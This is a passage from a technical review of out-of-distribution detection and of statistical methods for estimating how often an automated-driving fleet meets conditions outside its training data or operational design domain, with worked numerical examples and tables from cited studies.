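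The flows could separate the sets when the researchers explicitly trained them to give one set high density and the other low density, but ordinary training did not produce this separation. Restricting how much information the layers could pass on made a flow fitted to clothing assign lower density to digits than to clothing. The same change narrowed the gap for a flow fitted to celebrity faces, but house numbers still received slightly higher density than faces.

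### Correcting for complexity

One remedy builds on the observation that models assign too high a density to simple images. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, scored 12 sets of images with models fitted to CIFAR-10. They measured an image's complexity by its size after lossless compression, for example as a PNG file. The correlation between log density and compressed size was below −0.9. When they averaged the pixels of random-noise images over larger and larger blocks, the density rose at each step.

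Their corrected score subtracts the compressed size L(x), also in bits per dimension:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

A higher score means a less familiar image. In an invented example, an image of a house number at 2.4 bits that compresses to 1.6 bits scores 0.8, while a photograph at 3.5 bits that compresses to 3.3 bits scores 0.2. The house number now counts as less familiar, although it has the higher density.

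The table gives the AUROC for two models fitted to CIFAR-10.

| Images compared with CIFAR-10 training images | Glow, density | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, density | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
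| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| New CIFAR-10 images | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The correction reverses the result for house numbers, but it helps less when both sets contain varied photographs. The score in the last row should be 0.5, because those images come from the same source as the training set. With Glow, the corrected score is 0.618, so part of the correction's apparent success on the other sets may come from separating training images from any new image. Comparing the other sets with held-out images from the training source would remove this effect.

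### Typicality tests

A different remedy is to flag density values that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low. In the 1,000-dimensional example, the log densities of samples have a mean of −1,419 and a standard deviation of about 22. The log density at the centre is −919, about 22 standard deviations above the mean, so a two-sided test flags it.

Nalisnick and colleagues based their 2019 test on this idea. The test averages −ln p(x) over a batch of M images, compares the result with the training-set average, and raises an alarm if the two differ by more than a threshold. They set the threshold by resampling batches from held-out familiar images, aiming for a 1% false alarm rate. The observed rate in the tests below was between 0 and 2%.

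| Flow fitted to | Unfamiliar images | Flagged, batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

Kirichenko and colleagues object that in most applications, inputs do not arrive in batches that are entirely familiar or entirely unfamiliar. A vehicle's inputs come closer to such batches than most, since ten consecutive frames usually show the same conditions. But those frames are not independent, so the detection rates in the table would not apply, and a manufacturer would have to set the threshold using real sequences of frames.

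The test cannot work when familiar and unfamiliar images have the same density values. For a flow fitted to celebrity faces, CIFAR-10 photographs had an average closer to the training average than new faces did. With a PixelCNN fitted to clothing images, the test flagged only 1% of 25-image batches from NotMNIST, an unrelated set, compared with 5% of batches of new clothing images.

Density of states estimation, which Morningstar and colleagues proposed in 2021, generalises the idea. It calculates several statistics from the model for each image and measures how common that combination of values is among familiar images. This helps only if at least one statistic differs between familiar and unfamiliar images.

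Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that, for practically any test that reduces an input to one score, some unfamiliar distribution produces exactly the same scores as the familiar one, so the test does no better than guessing at telling them apart. For example, if ten kinds of street scene all have the same density, and a fleet used to all ten moves to a district where it meets only one, the density values stay the same even though the mix of conditions has changed.

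Researchers disagree about why the model gave house numbers a high density. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, think the model may be sound, because its samples need not fall where its density is highest. Zhang and colleagues think the model is poorly fitted. They argue that the source of CIFAR-10 would never produce a house number, so a correct model would give house numbers a density of zero. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that the two sets of images are cleanly separate, since adding even slight random noise to the pixels makes every image possible.

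The answer matters less for a safety case than for image recognition. An unseen operating condition is one the fleet might encounter, so a correct model of the fleet's driving would give it a small positive probability, but its density could be high or low.

### The ratio of two densities

Zhang and Wischik argue that the right test compares two densities, p_in for familiar inputs and p_out for unfamiliar ones. The test flags an input x when the ratio R = p_out(x)/p_in(x) is large. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false-alarm rate detects more of the inputs that p_out describes.

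The ratio also does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because changing from the rain rate to its logarithm multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. For example, if rain in the unfamiliar conditions has a mean of 10 mm an hour, R at a rate of 10 mm an hour is about 11 on either scale.

Calculating R requires somebody to supply p_out by guessing what unseen conditions look like. Suppose a measure of image contrast follows a standard normal distribution in familiar conditions. One engineer expects glare and darkness to spread the values and assumes a standard deviation of 3 for unseen conditions. Another expects fog to narrow the spread and assumes 0.1. For an image with a contrast of 0, the first assumption gives R = 0.33 and the second gives R = 10. For an image with a contrast of 3, the first gives 18 and the second practically zero, so the engineers would reach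 opposite conclusions about both images.

Many earlier remedies rely on an unstated assumption of this kind. Zhang and Wischik rewrite them as ratios, which makes each remedy's assumption about the unseen explicit.

| Method | What stands in for the unseen |
|---|---|
| Plain density threshold | A constant density everywhere |
| Training with other real images | A large general collection of pictures |
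| Removing the background | Familiar images with random changes |
| Correcting for complexity | Whatever a general-purpose compressor encodes in few bits |
| Removing local detail | A model that looks only at small patches |

A stand-in that works for one kind of unfamiliar image can make another kind harder to detect. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compares several detection methods on a variational autoencoder trained on images of clothing. The ratio in the next table uses randomly altered familiar images as its stand-in for unfamiliar ones.

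| Unfamiliar images | Density | Ratio | Complexity correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.165 | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| House numbers | 0.998 | 0.546 | 0.999 |
| LSUN photographs | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.508 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.490 |

Both remedies greatly improve the AUROC for digits. But the ratio lowers it almost to chance level for house numbers, and the complexity correction does the same for photographs and noise. The plain density had separated all three almost perfectly. Other methods in the comparison performed more consistently. The paper's own method scored between 0.887 and 1.000 across eight sets, and one version of likelihood regret, an earlier method, scored between 0.961 and 1.000. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, likewise report that methods trained on altered familiar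 images fail on certain sets.

Developers can build a reasonable p_out for conditions they can name, such as snow or a foreign road sign, by collecting examples, but they have nothing to build it from for conditions they haven't listed. Zhang and Wischik suspect that real images make a better stand-in for unseen conditions than altered ones because they resemble or overlap with the images in the tests. If so, good test results show that the stand-in matched the test images, but they don't show how well it matches conditions that nobody anticipated.

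Even a correct ratio does not give the frequency that the safety case needs. Let a be the share of all inputs that are unfamiliar. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a particular input x is one of them:

P(unfamiliar | x) = a·R / (a·R + 1 − a)

With R = 100, this probability is 9% if a is 0.001, 50% if a is 0.01, and 92% if a is 0.1. The formula requires a as an input, but a is the frequency the engineer set out to estimate.

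### Learned features detect better

A maker could object that these failures come mostly from models of raw pixels, which current monitors avoid, and the evidence supports much of this. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted flows to 1,792 features per image, taken from a network trained on ImageNet, instead of to pixels. Flows fitted to house numbers or to faces had an AUROC close to 1 against the other datasets. The flow fitted to CIFAR-10 now gave house numbers a lower average density than photographs, with an AUROC of 0.73. Some features also reached low miss rates in Keser and colleagues' driving benchmark, which further supports the objection.

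The improvement comes from the features, which differ between objects because the network learned to tell objects apart. A density model can then measure differences that matter to people as distances between features. This is the prior knowledge that Le Lan and Dinh ask for. It covers only what the network learned to represent, which would explain why good features for one task can be poor for another. The AUROC of 0.73 is also far from reliable detection, and Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues' flow missed most house numbers even though it used features.

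### Ranking and frequency

Features with an AUROC of 0.99 would work very well for an alarm, but an AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a familiar image has a log density of −100 and an unfamiliar one has −120, their densities differ by a factor of about 500 million. Dividing all log densities by ten reduces that factor to about 7 but leaves every ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. A test of ranking therefore cannot show which factor, if either, reflects how often the two conditions occur.

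The AUROC also does not depend on the number of unfamiliar images in the test set. A test with 100 pictures of floods and one with 10,000 should give the same score, apart from random variation, so the score cannot show how often floods occur. Even with a perfect detector, engineers would still have to run it on representative driving and count the floods.

Engineers can still get a probability from a fitted model by drawing samples and counting how many fall in a specified region. This works for cut-ins described by gap and speed, where "closer than 2 m" defines the region and recorded cases lie near it. With images, someone has to decide which samples show a flood. If the recordings contain no floods, the count reflects the model's architecture and training, and another model that fits the recordings equally well could give a very different count.

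Ranking is more useful in the search for unlisted kinds. Labellers will probably find new kinds sooner if they start with the drives that have the most unusual scores than if they pick drives at random. If they find 12 drives of unlisted kinds among the 1,000 most unusual out of 100,000, the share in the whole log is at least 0.012%. To estimate how much higher it is, they also have to check a random sample of the other 99,000 drives.

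## Estimating exposure from monitor alarms

An on-board monitor checks every trip the fleet makes, whereas labellers can check a few thousand drives. The share of trips with an alarm differs from the out-of-scope probability p because some alarms are false and some unseen conditions raise no alarm. Engineers can correct for both errors if they know how often each happens.

### Correcting the alarm rate

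Let a be the share of trips with an alarm, s the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Unseen conditions occur on a share p of trips, and the monitor raises an alarm on a share s of those. It also raises an alarm on a share f of the familiar trips. Together these give:

a = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives:

p = (a − f) / (s − f)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm on 1.2% of trips and its false-alarm rate f is 1%. With s = 0.9, p is 0.002 / 0.89, or about 0.0022. With s = 0.3, the same alarm rate gives 0.002 / 0.29, or about 0.0069. If f is instead 1.2%, false alarms account for every alarm and p is zero, whatever s is.

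| False-alarm rate f | p if s = 0.9 | p if s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 0.0045 | 0.0137 |
| 0.010 | 0.0022 | 0.0069 |
| 0.011 | 0.0011 | 0.0035 |
| 0.012 | 0 | 0 |

Raising f by 0.001, a tenth of its value, halves the estimate. With f = 0.013 the formula gives a negative p, which means the error from chance or a wrong value of f is larger than the signal. Common conditions don't have this problem. If 10% of trips raised an alarm, p would be about 10% with f at either 0.010 or 0.012.

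Sampling error alone can make the estimate of p too imprecise. Suppose the monitor raised an alarm on 120 of 10,000 road trips and on 50 of 5,000 trips known to be familiar. The standard errors of a and f are 0.0011 and 0.0014. Combining them and dividing by s − f gives a standard error of 0.0020 for p, almost as large as the estimate of 0.0022. The 95% upper bound is about 0.0055. With unlimited road data, the standard error would still be 0.0016 because of the uncertainty in f, and reducing it to 0.0002 would take about 310,000 trips known to be familiar.

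*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) argues that publishers of datasets that consist of a detector's hits should report the prevalence and both error rates, since users typically see only the number of hits. The share of correct alarms cannot replace these figures, because in the example it is about 17% whether s is 0.9 or 0.3.

An engineer can find a lower bound on p without knowing s. Since s cannot exceed 1, p is at least (0.012 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01), or 0.0020. But a safety case needs an upper bound on p, which requires a lower bound on s. The risk bound also depends on s, through the share of trips in which the monitor misses an unseen condition. This share is p × (1 − s), which is 0.00022 if s = 0.9 and 0.0048 if s = 0.3.

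### False alarms on held-out drives

To estimate f, engineers usually run the monitor on familiar drives held out from its training. The estimate is too high if some of those drives contain unseen conditions that nobody noticed. If unseen conditions are as common in the held-out drives as on the road, the monitor raises alarms equally often on both, and the formula gives p = 0. In general, the formula estimates roughly how much more common unseen conditions are on the road than in the held-out drives.

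The estimate of p can also be too high. Held-out drives often cover fewer routes and less varied weather than the fleet meets, which makes the estimate of f too low. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes a related problem in image classifiers. A single threshold gives different false-alarm rates for different classes, so the overall rate changes with the mix of classes.

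The same can happen with day and night. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 3% at night and 0.5% by day. If 20% of the held-out drives are at night, f is 0.010. If the fleet does 28% of its driving at night, its true f is 0.012. That difference is enough to turn an estimate of 0.0022 into zero, although the day and night rates stayed the same. Engineers should therefore measure f separately for each common condition and weight the results by the share of the fleet's driving done in that condition.

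### Conformal p-values

With a threshold set on familiar data for a chosen false-alarm rate α, as in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (2020), a detector accepts familiar inputs with a probability close to 1 − α. Conformal methods replace "close to" with a guarantee. They compare a new drive's score with the scores of n familiar drives, called the calibration set, where a higher score means a less familiar drive:

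p-value = (1 + number of calibration drives that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

This p-value is unrelated to the out-of-scope probability p. If nine of 999 calibration drives score at least as high as the new drive, the p-value is 10/1,000, or 0.01. A monitor that raises an alarm at p-values of 0.01 or below does so only when the new drive's score is among the ten highest of the 1,000. A familiar drive is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so it sets off a false alarm at most 1% of the time.

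The argument requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the new drive and the calibration drives would not change the probability of their scores. Consecutive frames from one drive violate this, and so do winter drives compared with a summer calibration set.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. For one set of 999 drives, the true false-alarm rate f could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%. If the monitor then raises an alarm on 1.2% of road trips and s is 0.9, p could be anything from zero to about 0.008. Even knowing that f is at most 0.01 would give only a lower bound on p. The safety case needs an upper bound on p, which requires a lower bound on f.

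The calculation does not depend on how often unfamiliar drives occur. The cap on false alarms is 1% whether a fleet never meets an unseen condition or meets one on every tenth trip. A p-value of 0.01 therefore does not mean that the drive has a 99% chance of being unfamiliar. In the opening example with s = 0.9, only about one alarm in six is correct.

### Detection rates depend on the test images

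Developers can estimate f from held-out drives, but not s, because nobody has collected data from the unseen conditions. Prashant and Easwaran likewise observe in *PAC-Based Formal Verification for Out-of-Distribution Data Detection* that a detector's performance is hard to guarantee because it is hard to characterise what makes an input unfamiliar. Developers therefore have to estimate s using stand-ins for the unseen conditions, and the estimate depends heavily on which stand-ins they choose.

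Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, measured this dependence as part of research on safety arguments for automated driving. They trained four image-recognition networks on CIFAR-10 and saved each one every ten training rounds. They then tested three supervisors, their word for monitors that reject inputs unlike a network's training data, on 10,000 images from each of three unfamiliar sources. The table gives the false-alarm rate for one supervisor, ODIN, when its threshold is set to detect 95% of the unfamiliar images. ODIN slightly alters each image and checks how confident the network is about the result.

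| Network | Other photographs (Tiny ImageNet) | House numbers | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 56% | 10% | 8% |
| VGG16 | 61% | 45% | almost 100% |
| WRN-28 | 48% | 42% | 0.5% |
| WRN-40 | 63% | 34% | 27% |

With WRN-28, the supervisor had to reject 0.5% of familiar images to catch the noise, but 42% to catch the house numbers. A vehicle needs one threshold for everything it meets, so its detection rate would differ greatly between these sources. Tiny ImageNet is difficult partly because some of its classes also occur in CIFAR-10. Some of the "misses" are therefore familiar images, which makes the measured detection rate too low.

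False-alarm rates this high also make the alarm correction almost useless for rare conditions. If f is 10%, s is 95% and p is 0.2%, the monitor raises an alarm on 10.17% of inputs.

Small changes to a network mattered nearly as much as the choice of images. Among versions whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, the AUROC varied by up to 10 points on Tiny ImageNet and up to 20 on house numbers. Henriksson and colleagues found nothing in the training results that indicated which version would be easier to supervise. The study used no road images, so its percentages are a poor guide to how a vehicle's monitor would perform, but its method is worth copying. A maker can test its own monitor on several unfamiliar sources and use the lowest detection rate in the correction.

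The test also needs a time limit for detection, as in the earlier example of heavy rain. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, found that detectors with good AUROC scores could still be slow to cross their alarm thresholds.

### Data from other regions and simulated fog

Images from another country are an easy stand-in for unseen conditions. In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) ran three networks on recordings from other places. The networks had been trained on Cityscapes images to label every pixel of a street image. For each pixel, the researchers measured how far the network's output lay from its typical output for the pixel's class, using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the spread of the data. They then rejected the pixels with the largest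 distances.

They asked whether rejecting pixels could reduce the error, defined as 1 minus the overlap between predicted and true regions, to 15% while keeping at least half of the pixels. Their AUC scores are areas under the same kind of curve as the AUROC, but appear to measure how well the distance separates correctly predicted pixels from incorrectly predicted ones, since the networks' own training images also get a score.

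| Images | AUC, three networks | Pixels kept at 15% error |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes validation images, Germany | 0.88–0.89 | 98–99% |
| KITTI-360 validation images, Karlsruhe | 0.72–0.79 | 46–93% |
| A2D2, south-east Germany | 0.61–0.69 | 0–43% |
| BDD100K, United States | 0.61–0.73 | under 1% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 0.54–0.69 | under 1% |

The scores are low on the American images and nearly as low on A2D2, which comes from the same country as Cityscapes, so geographic distance explains them poorly. Henriksson and colleagues suggest that differences in cameras and labels are responsible. Some BDD100K cameras do not face forwards, and A2D2 divides some classes more finely, for example by separating drivable cobblestones from normal road. If a monitor reacts to the camera, its measured s is too high for a fleet that encounters new conditions through its usual cameras, and the estimate of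 p is too low.

The study supports rejecting doubtful pixels in places similar to the training cities. On several other sets, stricter rejection increased one network's error because it removed correct pixels first. The results also somewhat overstate performance, because the researchers chose the range of thresholds separately for each image, which they acknowledge is infeasible in a moving vehicle. The study measures error and the share of pixels kept, so it doesn't provide s or f for the alarm correction.

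Simulated fog and pasted objects avoid the camera problem. In *A Unified Benchmark for Out of Distribution Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine detectors on simulated and real driving images, using three artificial weather effects and four kinds of deliberate attack on the images. Detectors based on distances between features performed best, followed closely by density models. Detectors that try to reconstruct the image were less consistent.

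Such a test can be used to choose between detectors, but it may overestimate s. In the foundation-model benchmark, s was 1 on synthetic rain but 0.65 on real rain. With a = 0.012 and f = 0.01, the synthetic value gives p = 0.0020 and the real value gives p = 0.0031. Simulation also covers only the conditions that somebody thought to simulate.

### Reviewing alarms and silent trips

Human review of road data avoids the need for stand-ins. In *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024), people label every input that raises an alarm and a small random share of those that do not. Weighting the random sample correctly gives an unbiased estimate of the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass as familiar. This share is the paper's false-positive rate, which is 1 − s in the notation here.

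The same design also yields p. Suppose a fleet makes 100,000 trips, of which 1,200 raise an alarm, and reviewers find unseen conditions on 200 of those. They also review 2,000 of the 98,800 silent trips at random and find unseen conditions on 10, or 0.5%. About 494 silent trips would then contain one, which gives 694 in all:

- The out-of-scope probability is 694 / 100,000, or 0.0069.
- The detection rate is 200 / 694, or 0.29.
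- The false-alarm rate is 1,000 / 99,306, or 0.010.

These match the case with s = 0.3 in the opening example, but here all three figures come from the fleet's own trips. Reviewing only the alarms could not have shown that the monitor missed most of the unseen conditions.

The random sample of silent trips determines the precision, because each sampled trip found to contain an unseen condition represents about 49 silent trips. With ten such trips, the 95% interval for p runs from about 0.0044 to 0.011. If reviewers had found none, up to 148 silent trips could still have contained an unseen condition, so p would be at most about 0.0035 and s at least 0.57, both at 95% confidence.

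The interval does not account for reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers overlook half of the unseen conditions on trips without alarms, the estimate of p falls to 0.0045. Reviewers may also look harder for something strange when they know an alarm sounded, so a maker should mix trips with and without alarms and hide which are which. Even careful reviewers cannot see what the sensors did not record, such as the depth of standing water.

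### Monitors in the safety lifecycle

*Out-of-Distribution Detection as Support for Autonomous Driving Safety Lifecycle* (Henriksson, Ursing and colleagues, 2023) proposes three uses for a monitor. The frequency of novel inputs could help developers decide whether software is ready for release. The inputs could also guide data collection and extension of the ODD. On the road, a run of novel inputs could prompt the vehicle to stop safely.

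The first proposal needs the correction above. A monitor that detects nothing can easily meet a release rule such as "alarms on fewer than 1% of trips", so the rule should limit the upper bound on p instead. The second proposal only needs alarms that lead engineers to useful examples, so it can work even when s is poorly known. The third needs s and f for whole sequences of inputs, which may differ greatly from the rates for single images.

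The evidence behind the proposals is limited. In his doctoral thesis, *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning*, Henriksson (2023) describes the lifecycle paper as a vision that came out of workshops with several companies. He also covers SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system with a complete public safety case that includes an outlier detector. SMIRK's developers built its dataset in a driving simulator, and Henriksson recommends further tests of outlier detectors in real conditions.

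Fleet monitoring more broadly is at an early stage. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (April 2026) described safety assessment of vehicles in use as still conceptual and not yet operational.

### Monitors of limits and monitors of features

A monitor can check measured quantities against the written ODD or camera features against the training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these two types and adds a third in a study of runway detection for landing aircraft. The third type looks for signs that the model itself is failing, such as a detected object that vanishes between frames. It can help prevent accidents, but its alarms indicate probable model errors, which also happen in familiar conditions.

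Bounds on measured quantities are easy to check because engineers can measure s and f directly against a better instrument. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) gives such bounds for an automated parking system. For example, heavy rain starts at 0.77 cm an hour, and the worst of five grades of fog has a visibility below 60 metres. If a car's rain sensor detects 95% of the hours above the limit (s), wrongly flags 0.05% of the others (f) and raises an alarm in 0.24% of all hours, p is 0.0019 / 0.9495, or about 0.0020.

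Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also use software to refine the limits from simulated drives. Some of the refined rules conflict as printed. For example, at 60 km/h in dry weather, with the same light, fog and sun angle, one rule puts the car outside the ODD and another puts it inside. Analysts need a consistent way to resolve such conflicts before they can count exits from the ODD.

The count also depends on how long a departure from the ODD must last to count as an exit. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026), SAE's standard J3016 allows an automated driving system to operate briefly outside its ODD after a sudden change such as bad weather, and this does not necessarily count as an "ODD exit". A twenty-second cloudburst might then add to the time outside the ODD without adding to the number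 of exits. By contrast, one exit may last several minutes if a remote operator guides a car through a roadworks site that its ODD excludes.

Feature monitors compare inputs with the training data, as in *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving* (2023), so an alarm doesn't necessarily mean the vehicle has left its ODD. Some alarms come from software errors that change the data while conditions on the road stay the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a software module that assumes Celsius when the system works in Fahrenheit.

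The table sets out which of the three events each type can count.

| Event | Monitor of written limits | Monitor of learned features |
|---|---|---|
| ODD exit | Yes, for every limit that a sensor measures | Only exits that change the images, mixed with other causes |
| Data gap | Only combinations that engineers have listed, such as rain in darkness on a street with tram rails | Yes, after correction for errors and removal of exits |
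| Unlisted kind | No | Only those it detects, and only after people review the alarms |

If a vehicle has both types of monitor, their alarm counts should not be added together, because one event, such as a cloudburst, can trigger both. If the feature monitor raises an alarm while the vehicle is outside a written limit, the event should count once, as an exit.

Reviewers can sort the remaining alarms, but each group needs its own detection rate. Suppose that 30 of the 200 correct alarms in the review example came from unlisted kinds. Dividing 30 by the overall detection rate of 0.29 gives an estimate of about 104 such trips, which is valid only if the monitor detects unlisted kinds as well as the rest. Without that assumption, the alarms show only that at least 30 of the 100,000 trips, or 0.03%, met an unlisted kind. Reviewers can estimate the detection rate for unlisted kinds if they also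 sort what they find in the random sample of silent trips.

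## Checking the estimate as roads, seasons and software change

An estimate of how often a fleet meets unseen conditions describes the trips it came from. If the fleet expands to a wetter city, drives through its first winter or receives new software, the estimate can become wrong even if the original calculation was correct. Engineers can correct for some of these changes with data they already have, but for others they need field measurements to detect when the estimate no longer holds.

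### Reweighting by the operational profile

The operational profile is the mix of conditions a fleet meets in use, with their frequencies. If a share w of trips falls in each class of conditions, and a share p of the trips in that class includes an ODD exit, the overall exit rate is:

p(overall) = Σ w(class) · p(class), summed over all classes

Suppose exits occur on 0.0001 of dry trips and 0.004 of storm trips. If storm trips make up 2% of all trips, the overall rate is 0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.004, or about 0.00018. If their share rises to 10%, the overall rate becomes 0.90 × 0.0001 + 0.10 × 0.004 = 0.00049. The fleet then has about 2.75 times as many exits per trip, although the rates for dry and storm trips haven't changed.

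The new estimate is also less certain. If the log contains 100,000 trips, the storm rate comes from 8 exits on 2,000 trips, and the dry rate from about 10 exits on 98,000. Increasing the share of storm trips from 2% to 10% raises the standard error of the overall rate from 0.00004 to 0.00014, because more of the result depends on those 8 exits. If the 2,000 storm trips took place in only a few storms, the real uncertainty is larger.

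The same weights can also adjust the estimate of the unseen mass. Suppose that 5 of the 25 kinds seen once in the earlier log of 10,000 trips occurred on its 200 storm trips. Under the new profile, each storm trip counts five times as much and each dry trip counts 0.92 times as much. The estimate rises from 0.0025 to (5 × 5 + 20 × 0.92)/10,000, or 0.0043.

Reweighting assumes that the rate within each class stays the same. That is doubtful if "storm" meant a summer shower in the old city and means a tropical downpour in the new one. Finer classes help, but each contains fewer trips.

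A class with no data cannot be reweighted. If snow will affect 1% of trips next winter and the log contains no snow, the snow term is 0.01 times an unknown exit rate between 0 and 1. In the worst case, snow adds 0.01 to the overall rate, about twenty times the contribution of all other conditions combined. About 300 independent snow trips without an exit would limit the snow term to about 0.0001, at 95% confidence.

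Other changes affect different parts of the calculation. In the table, s is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and m the probability that the fallback is safe after detection.

| Change | What to estimate again | What the old data still support |
|---|---|---|
| New city or season | Shares of conditions, and exit rates in classes that differ | Exit rates in classes that match |
| New routing software | Shares of conditions | Exit rates within each class |
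| New wording of the ODD | The number of exits, by recounting the same logs | The recorded weather, speeds and positions |
| New camera or retrained detector | s, f and the monitor's threshold | How often the weather and traffic conditions occur |
| New fallback | m | Exposure, s and f |

### One failure rate for all roads

Many statistical arguments for automated vehicles estimate a single accident rate from all the miles driven, without dividing operating conditions into classes. Popov (2025) criticises this approach in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*. Such a model counts a million miles on quiet motorways the same as a million in city traffic, so it cannot account for changes in the mix of conditions.

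His alternative keeps two sets of uncertain quantities. One is the share of miles that the fleet drives in each operating condition, and the other is the accident rate per mile in each. The overall rate is the sum of their products, as in the formula above, but each share and each rate now has a probability distribution that new driving updates:

- A Dirichlet distribution describes the shares. It has one number per condition, which works like a count of miles already driven there, and each new mile adds 1 to the count for its condition.
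- A beta distribution describes each accident rate. With parameters α and β, its average is α/(α + β). An accident adds 1 to α, and a mile without one adds 1 to β.

Popov's invented example has five conditions and a fleet of five cars that drive 500 miles without an accident. The table gives the average shares and rates before and after those miles, calculated from his distributions.

| Condition | Share of miles, before | Share of miles, after | Accidents per mile, before | Accidents per mile, after |
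|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 22.8% | 0.0066 | 0.0047 |
| 2 | 10% | 22.2% | 0.0025 | 0.0022 |
| 3 | 40% | 24.8% | 0.0013 | 0.0012 |
| 4 | 30% | 17.7% | 0.0020 | 0.0019 |
| 5 | 10% | 12.5% | 0.0025 | 0.0021 |

The accident rate fell in every condition, but the expected overall rate rose from 0.00229 to 0.00245 per mile because the cars had driven far more than expected in condition 1, the most dangerous one. With the old share of miles for each condition, the same 500 miles would have lowered the overall rate to 0.00195.

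The rise depends on treating the 500 miles as evidence about future driving. That is reasonable for miles in service, but test teams often seek out difficult roads, and the model would then overestimate how often customers will use those roads. A maker should update the shares from service trips only, but can update the accident rates from both service and test trips. The shares moved so far partly because the starting distribution was given the weight of only 100 miles, and partly because the model treats consecutive miles as independent evidence about the mix.

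The model also assumes that evidence from one condition is irrelevant to the others. Popov acknowledges that this may be hard to justify, since one fault can cause accidents in several conditions. He points out that a single-rate model assumes the opposite, that a mile in any condition is equally good evidence about all of them. The actual dependence between conditions is probably somewhere between these extremes, and he suggests modelling it with copulas.

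A second paper, *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (Popov, 2025), combines each vehicle's own mix of conditions with accident rates learned from the whole fleet. In the example above, one car drove 45 of its 100 miles in condition 3 and 7 in condition 1, while another drove 7 miles in condition 3 and 45 in condition 1. Using the fleet's updated rates, the expected accident rate is 0.0018 per mile for the first car and 0.0032 for the second. If the target were 0.0025, the fleet as a whole would meet it but the second car would not. A maker could then restrict only the vehicles that operate in such conditions, instead of recalling all of them.

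The evidence for the method comes from invented examples. Popov looked for real data in accident databases from the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, but found none detailed enough. A fleet operator has the necessary records and can apply the same calculation to exits by counting trips with an exit instead of miles with an accident.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian methods need a prior, and few experts can justify a complete distribution over possible rates. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires only a partial description of the prior. In the version that Popov describes, the assessor supplies a confidence θ that the rate is at most ε, and a lower bound on the rate. CBI then calculates the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with these statements would give after the new data.

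The least favourable prior turns out to have only two possible rates. If n trips pass without an event and the safety case needs the rate to be at most b, where b is larger than ε, one of these rates is ε and the other is just above b. The guaranteed confidence is then:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / (θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ)

Suppose a maker needs to show that exits occur on at most 0.0005 of trips, and experts have some prior confidence that the rate is at most 0.0001.

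| Prior confidence θ | After 1,000 trips without an exit | After 5,000 | After 10,000 | Trips needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 45% | 86% | 12,900 |
| 50% | 60% | 88% | 98% | 7,400 |
| 90% | 93% | 98.5% | 99.8% | 1,900 |

The 3/n rule requires about 6,000 trips for the same bound. With CBI the number varies almost sevenfold with θ, so after a few thousand uneventful trips the answer still depends largely on the experts' opinion. It also depends on the gap between ε and b. If the experts can only state their confidence in b itself, the guaranteed confidence stays at θ however long the fleet drives without an exit, because the least favourable prior then has one rate at b and the other barely above it. The two rates are too close to distinguish with any realistic amount of driving.

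CBI therefore protects against an optimistic choice of prior once θ is given, but not against an optimistic θ. The safety case has to justify θ with separate evidence, such as weather records, and should also show the result for lower values of θ.

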